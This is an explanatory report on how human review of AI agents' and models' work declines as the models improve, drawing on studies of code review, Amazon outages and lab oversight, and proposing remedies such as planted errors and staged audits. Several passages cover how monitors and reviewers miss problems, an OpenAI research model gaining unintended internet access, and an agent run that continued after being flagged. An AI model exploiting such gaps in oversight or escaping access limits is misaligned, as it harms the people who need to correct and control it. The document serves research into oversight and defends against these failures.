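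Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For these users, an automated check may add oversight where there was none.

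Anthropic did not vary the agent's quality, so none of this shows that people approve more carelessly when the agent improves. But a better agent should propose fewer dangerous commands, and people are more likely to miss a problem when it is rare.

### How experienced users watch an agent

According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

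Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from checking every action to stepping in when something seems unusual. Experienced users therefore seem to have changed how they watch rather than stopped watching. The figures do not measure whether they still catch as many errors. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise as approvals fell even if users were no more alert. Users may also interrupt just to add an instruction.

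The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work periods nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Jumps would have been more likely if users had been responding mainly to better models, although people may take weeks to notice an improvement. Users' growing familiarity could explain the smooth rise at least as well as better models.

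### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

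The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

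The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |

The number of changes people reviewed more than doubled, but the number that went through without human review grew about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

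Overload seems a better explanation than misplaced trust in AI. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. People were just as likely to review the AI-authored ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them, so reviewers apparently did not scrutinize AI code less. The total volume of code had grown faster than their capacity to review it.

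The study also can't link the fall in review to better models. Anthropic released three new models during the period, and He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each one raised output. But they found an equally large effect when they tested a date with no release, so they could not separate the models' effect from that of the general growth in AI use.

### What reverts miss

The company's records showed no harm from less human review. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 40% while all pull requests per developer rose 80%, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. After merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature.

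Engineers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that reverting is easier than writing a fix. They may never revert a change that introduced a security hole nobody has found, or a payout formula that is wrong for one customer in 10,000. Code that works but is hard to understand can slow down every later change without anyone reverting it. Even when a fault is visible, engineers may prefer to write a fix if other work already depends on the original change.

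Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, which gives some reason for concern. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that harms that develop more slowly remain possible.

The revert rate has much the same weakness as the insurer's count of caught errors, because it depends on people noticing mistakes. The study by He and colleagues had no equivalent of the interval cancers that reveal what breast screening has missed. AI review may have replaced human review at this company with no loss of quality, as AI support did in the Swedish screening trial, but a stable revert rate is weaker evidence of this than the trial's data on interval cancers.

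### Review at other organizations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found lighter review of pull requests with traces of AI use, at 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, a figure that hardly changed from early 2024 to June 2026. The rate for those with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

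By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may have spread their attention more thinly across all changes. But the other changes probably include AI-written code that nothing marks as such, and longer code could lower the number of comments per line even if people read it just as carefully.

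*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI. About two thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests came from people who did not own the code, so the lightest review often went to people who were probably least familiar with it.

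Adding an automated reviewer does not always reduce human review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Their maintainers, the people responsible for accepting changes, then reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote about 14% more comments on each. One reason is that bots submitted more and larger changes, and human contributors also submitted more at first, though later fewer than in comparable projects.

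### Time spent supervising agents

By August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic employees ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring groups of agents, which the company calls "meta-work".

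Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, relays that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months. Meta-work includes managing agents and writing standing instructions as well as checking output. The figure is a share of agent sessions, so it doesn't measure how many hours people spent supervising.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in one company's sessions came from agents waiting for human input. Neely points out that such a measure can count an employee who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. Still, when managers can see these delays but not missed errors, they have an obvious reason to remove approval steps and no figure for the errors this might let through.

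### Outages at Amazon

No public investigation appears to have established that a software failure happened because people checked AI work less. Two sets of incidents at Amazon come close, but the company disputes much of the reporting.

In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending stopped working in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the disruption to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed human error in setting access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool. Its new safeguards nevertheless included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

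In early March 2026, customers of Amazon's shopping site could not check out or see prices (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about recent incidents, and only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. On Amazon's account, the engineer's mistake looks more like automation bias than a result of reduced code review.

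Reports of Amazon's response also conflict. Fortune described a plan to have more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes, while Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites internal documents in which an executive announced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 important systems. Amazon's denial and the documents could both be accurate if the extra steps applied to every change to those systems, made with or without AI. NDTV also reports that engineers produced more code with AI, which caused problems for ordinary review.

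### Amazon's argument against repeated approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve agents' actions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that reviewers start out doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones, an example of normalization of deviance.

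Amazon instead limits what each agent may do and keeps a named person responsible for it. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine did not present these measures as foolproof.

Another Amazon employee and Anthropic have made similar arguments. Deoras, a scientist at Amazon's cloud division, told Fortune (2026) that the experts who build agents should correct them, but that the company did not want to overwhelm customers with that work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued in its February study that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Both companies benefit when customers find agents easier to use, but the experiment with dangerous commands supports their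 point about repeated approval requests.

Brandwine's argument does not support removing people from oversight altogether. Amazon itself added peer review after the December disruption, which is consistent with the argument if engineers seek access to live systems much less often than agents ask to run commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably matters of taste, but people seem to engage more when asked about the whole job.

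Making someone responsible for an agent gives them a reason to choose its permissions carefully. But as failures become rare, it gives them less reason to keep watching, just as liability motivates the insurer's clerk less when the model improves. Passi and Singh also warn that people can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. Whether Amazon's approach avoids this depends on whether the responsible person can see and control what the agent does.

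### Oversight at AI developers

Companies that develop AI also use agents to build their next models, so weak oversight of that work could affect much more than one program. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

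If harm is unlikely because a model cannot do much damage, that protection may disappear with the next model, even if Anthropic's staff check it just as carefully. In the formula for total harm, the loss per missed error would rise while the detection rate stayed the same. Stronger safeguards would then be worth more, so they complement the model's capability. A long period without serious harm would be weak evidence that the existing safeguards were good enough.

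Outsiders can't easily judge whether oversight is keeping up. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing a measure of how well the company oversees its agents, along with measures of how much AI research the agents do and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data. Published figures on oversight could show whether it weakens from one model to the next, if Anthropic keeps measuring it the same way.

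Vigilance can also rise as models improve. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stricter rules that followed, including no live internet access during frontier training and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. OpenAI tightened its oversight while its models were becoming more capable, but it did so after an incident that people noticed. NASA's extra safety staffing after Challenger did not last through a long period without incidents, and it is too early to know whether OpenAI's rules will.

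## Ways to keep checking effective, and to reduce it safely

OpenAI tightened its oversight after an incident, but an organization with a good model may go years without one. During that time it needs a way to keep its reviewers effective, or good evidence that it can do without them. The right remedy depends on why checking has weakened, since a bonus won't restore a clerk's lost skill and training won't help a clerk who has 47 seconds per letter.

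| Remedy | Problem it acts on | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Little reward for finding rare errors, which are also easy to miss | Theory, laboratory searches, airport practice | Planted errors can reach real use |
| Attention cameras | Looking away | Driving studies | Surveillance |
| Bonus for independent answers | Accepting advice to save effort | One experiment | Slower work, gaming |
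| Human answer first | Being swayed by the AI's answer | Mixed | Doing the work twice |
| Practice without AI | Fading skill | Indirect | Slower work |
| Staffing floor | Budget cuts and drift | Accidents and incidents | Paying for quiet periods |
| AI with known weak areas | Attention spread too thinly | Theory | The weak areas can move |
| Second AI model | Too few reviewers | Tests on planted errors | Both models can make the same mistake |

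### Paying people to find planted errors

A bonus for correct work has to grow as the model improves, which is the contracting paradox. Sentinel tasks, which contain a known, planted error, avoid this. Yin and colleagues propose that an employer replace the AI's output with a wrong one on a random share of tasks, ρ, and pay a bonus, b, whenever the worker corrects it. A worker who can't tell which tasks these are, and who is indifferent to risk, chooses the effort level e at which

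ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q(e) is the detection rate at effort e, and c(e) is the burden of that effort on the worker. With the assumptions used earlier for the insurer's clerk, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this becomes e = ρb, which no longer depends on the model error rate p.

If the insurer plants errors in 5% of letters and pays the clerk 10 for each one caught, the clerk chooses an effort of 0.5 and earns an expected bonus of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per letter, however good the model is. To get the same effort by paying for correct letters, the insurer needed a bonus of 5 per correct letter with the model that errs in 10% of letters, and 500 with the model that errs in 0.1%.

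The 0.25 leaves out the cost of making the planted errors, and the result is theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated workers who behaved largely as the theory assumes. The scheme also depends on clerks not recognizing the plants. If clerks can partly tell them apart, and so think an ordinary letter is a fifth less likely to be a plant, their effort on ordinary letters falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always spot a plant, they have no reason to check the other letters.

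The most convincing errors to plant are the model's own past mistakes, because they occurred naturally. A very good model makes few mistakes, so the insurer would also have to alter correct letters by hand, and clerks may learn to recognize the alterations.

Planted errors can also reach customers. At 1,000 letters a month, the insurer plants 50 errors, and a clerk who catches half of them misses 25, which someone has to stop before the letters go out. With the 0.1% model, the clerk misses a genuine error only about once every two months. If one in fifty of the missed plants reached a customer, planting would double the number of wrong letters sent. Claims from invented customers would remove this risk, as long as they look real.

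### What planted errors do for detection

Planting could help even without a bonus, because it makes errors less rare. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, both of which were rare. The experimenters then mixed in extra displays that always contained one of the two, and showed the students where it was after they answered. Students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.0%, without raising more false alarms.

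Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters resembling the target that the experimenters planted most often, but did not look at more letters. In another experiment, 160 students got no better at finding a target that the experimenters never planted. A clerk who often meets planted mistakes in policy numbers may therefore get no better at noticing a wrongful refusal.

Checking planted errors also takes time that reviewers could spend on real cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people read each image with having one person read it and use the time saved to read extra images with planted targets. With blurry discs that looked somewhat like tumours, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, and people told targets from harmless discs about equally well under either method. Chen and Howe advised against a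 clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists, but the result is a reason not to drop a second reader to make time for planted errors.

Airports have the most experience with planting. Their systems add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, and many countries require this. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the added threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

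The 88% probably overstates the share of real threats these screeners would catch. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those added to a bag. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since people who do well on added threats also do better on certification tests. But the scores don't show that adding threats helps screeners catch real bombs, which almost never appear.

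AI developers have begun to test their automated monitors with planted failures, but apparently not the human reviewers who back them up. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Their organization, Apollo Research, has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no published tests of this kind on human reviewers, and they expect any such test to overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

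### Watching the reviewer

Camera-based driver monitoring addresses the simplest failure, looking away. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that regulators require cameras that add up repeated short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also wanted alerts timed to keep each glance away as short as possible.

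Office work is harder to monitor, because a clerk can look at every line of a letter without comparing it with the policy. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the gaze, heart signals and actions of 36 people who were overseeing a coding agent. When the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not reveal, people often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. Participants readily found the fault when a test visibly failed.

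An organization should therefore measure what reviewers catch, because their activity and confidence are poor substitutes. Monitoring has other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use data on review times to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, as Tesla drivers learned when to nudge the wheel. They suggest treating missed planted errors as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

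### Keeping human judgment independent

A bonus for independent answers works best where people can improve on the AI's answers. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus that applied only when the AI was unsure raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually judged better than the AI did. Overall accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and people reported more mental effort. They also judged fewer images in five minutes, about 23.6 instead of 25.4, so they gave roughly 5% fewer correct answers in total. The scheme suits work where a mistake does much more harm than a delay, and it requires an AI whose stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

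Organizations can also have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop people from anchoring on the AI's suggestion, but it only partly protects them. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. An organization can still use the recorded answers to send every disagreement with the AI to a second person.

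Having clerks decide every claim before seeing the model's draft would double the work, but the insurer could have them do this for 50 randomly chosen claims a month. This would keep the clerks in practice and give the insurer independent decisions to check the model against. The evidence that practice preserves skill is indirect. In the mathematical model by Park and colleagues, people kept more of their skill when the AI was regularly unavailable, but the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill for practice to prevent.

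### Protecting reviewers' time

A staffing floor constrains managers rather than reviewers. It works best when it sets how much review each case gets, like the MASAI trial's rule on which mammograms needed two readers. When the insurer's letters increased tenfold, a minimum number of minutes per letter would have forced it to hire people or slow down, which a minimum number of clerks would not have done. A floor can't make anyone read carefully, and it means paying staff during quiet hours that a manager will want to cut. Audits and practice are good uses for those hours.

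Spare capacity matters most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues note that people at Anthropic review about 50 agent transcripts a week. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings, reviewing them at that rate would take nearly two years, although the company could presumably speed up. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An organization should therefore measure how long it takes to stop a problem as well as how often it notices one.

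### Knowing where to look

Reviewers can do much more with the same hours if they know where the model fails, which is why Knowledge at Wharton favours AI with predictable weak areas. Suppose all the errors of the insurer's 2% model fall in one known fifth of the letters, such as those about flood damage. The error rate in that fifth is 10%, the same as with the old model, which is high enough to keep a clerk alert. If the clerk reads only those letters and catches 90% of the errors, two of every thousand letters the model writes go out wrong. Reading every letter equally carefully would give the same result but take five times the work.

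The danger is that the model's weak area can change with a new version. If the new version handles floods well but makes mistakes about fires, the clerk following the same procedure will read the wrong letters, and the detection rate will fall sharply.

### Checking with a second model

A second model can read everything without getting tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. But a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this is more likely if both models come from the same developer or have the same underlying design.

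The overlap between models' errors can be large. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would produce 33%. The 60% figure comes largely from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show how often one model would miss another's errors in a letter. Still, the insurer would do well to buy its checker from a different developer.

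Automated checks are also much better at catching repeated failures than new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) draws on a study of 22 incidents in a working system of AI agents. An audit of past failures blocked 87% of repeats but would have prevented none of the failures the first time. People had caught about 70% of the incidents by looking at the results from a user's point of view.

### How to cut review on evidence

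An organization that wants to check less should first find out how often the model is wrong, by auditing a random sample that includes letters no clerk has read. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random letters contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a sample of that size with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p. If the sample contains an error or two, it has to be larger to support the same conclusion.

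| Errors found in the audit | To show errors are rarer than 1% | Rarer than 0.1% | Rarer than 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 letters | 3,000 letters | 30,000 letters |
| 1 | 470 letters | 4,700 letters | 47,000 letters |
| 2 | 630 letters | 6,300 letters | 63,000 letters |

These figures assume that the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a clean audit has to cover 37,500 letters to show that errors are rarer than one in 10,000. At 1,000 letters a month, even the 30,000 would take two and a half years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The insurer can't prove that very rare and serious errors are rare enough, so it will have to keep some review for them or make mistakes easy to reverse.

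The insurer also needs to know its detection rate. An ordinary audit gives only a rough estimate. Suppose clerks catch 10 errors in 1,000 letters, and an auditor then finds 2 more in a random sample of 200 letters they approved. That implies about 10 missed errors and a detection rate of 0.5, but with so few errors found, the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Planted errors can reveal a fall in detection with far fewer letters than a random audit. Suppose the insurer cuts review for a random half of its letters and leaves the other half unchanged. With the 2% model, a fall in the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the number of wrong letters sent, from two per thousand to four. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would have to audit about 9,200 letters in each half, or plant about 155 errors in each. Planted errors measure only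 how well clerks catch the kinds of error that were planted, so the random audit should continue at a lower rate to look for other kinds.

The insurer should cut review in stages, starting with letters where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Before each stage, it should write down the largest increase in missed errors it would accept, as the MASAI trial did. It should compare each result with the original level of review rather than the previous stage, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

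After a model update, a serious incident or a move to riskier claims, the insurer should return review to an earlier stage until new results justify cutting it again. Frequent updates would make this expensive. Testing a new version on the old one's known mistakes quickly catches repeats, but it won't reveal new kinds of error. Restoring review also requires people who can still do it, so the insurer shouldn't let all its experienced clerks go as soon as the first stage succeeds.

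### When the reviewer adds errors

Sometimes the better choice is to stop having people review individual outputs. A reviewer corrects some wrong outputs but also spoils some right ones. If f is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, review lowers the number of errors only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Review failed this test in the recruiter experiment, where people with the good AI spoiled more answers than they corrected. Better models make the test harder to pass. With the 2% model, a reviewer who catches half the errors can spoil about one right letter in 100 before review adds more errors than it removes. With the 0.1% model, the limit is about one in 2,000, and even a conscientious clerk might exceed it. In that case, relying on the AI alone is a reasonable choice.

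The test treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but one is often worse. Suppose a wrong letter about a house fire costs $10,000, and the clerk can't rewrite letters but can hold them for a second look, which costs $20 each. With the 0.1% model and a detection rate of 0.5, review prevents an average loss of $5 per letter. The clerk could wrongly hold a quarter of all letters before the delays cost that much, not counting the cost of reading. Before an organization removes a reviewer, it should therefore consider letting the reviewer hold the model's output but not overrule it.

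The law may also limit how far an organization can reduce checking. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems specifically mentions the need to stay alert to automation bias.

If an organization does remove reviewers, it should spend part of the savings on monitoring outcomes. The insurer could trace every complaint to the letter that caused it and make wrong decisions quick to reverse. This works well for errors that customers notice. But a customer who believes a wrongful refusal was correct won't complain, so an experienced adjuster would also have to reopen a random sample of refused claims.

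The insurer could assign its remaining clerks to appeals. Wrong letters should be much more common there than among all letters, so the clerks would find enough of them to stay alert and keep their skills.
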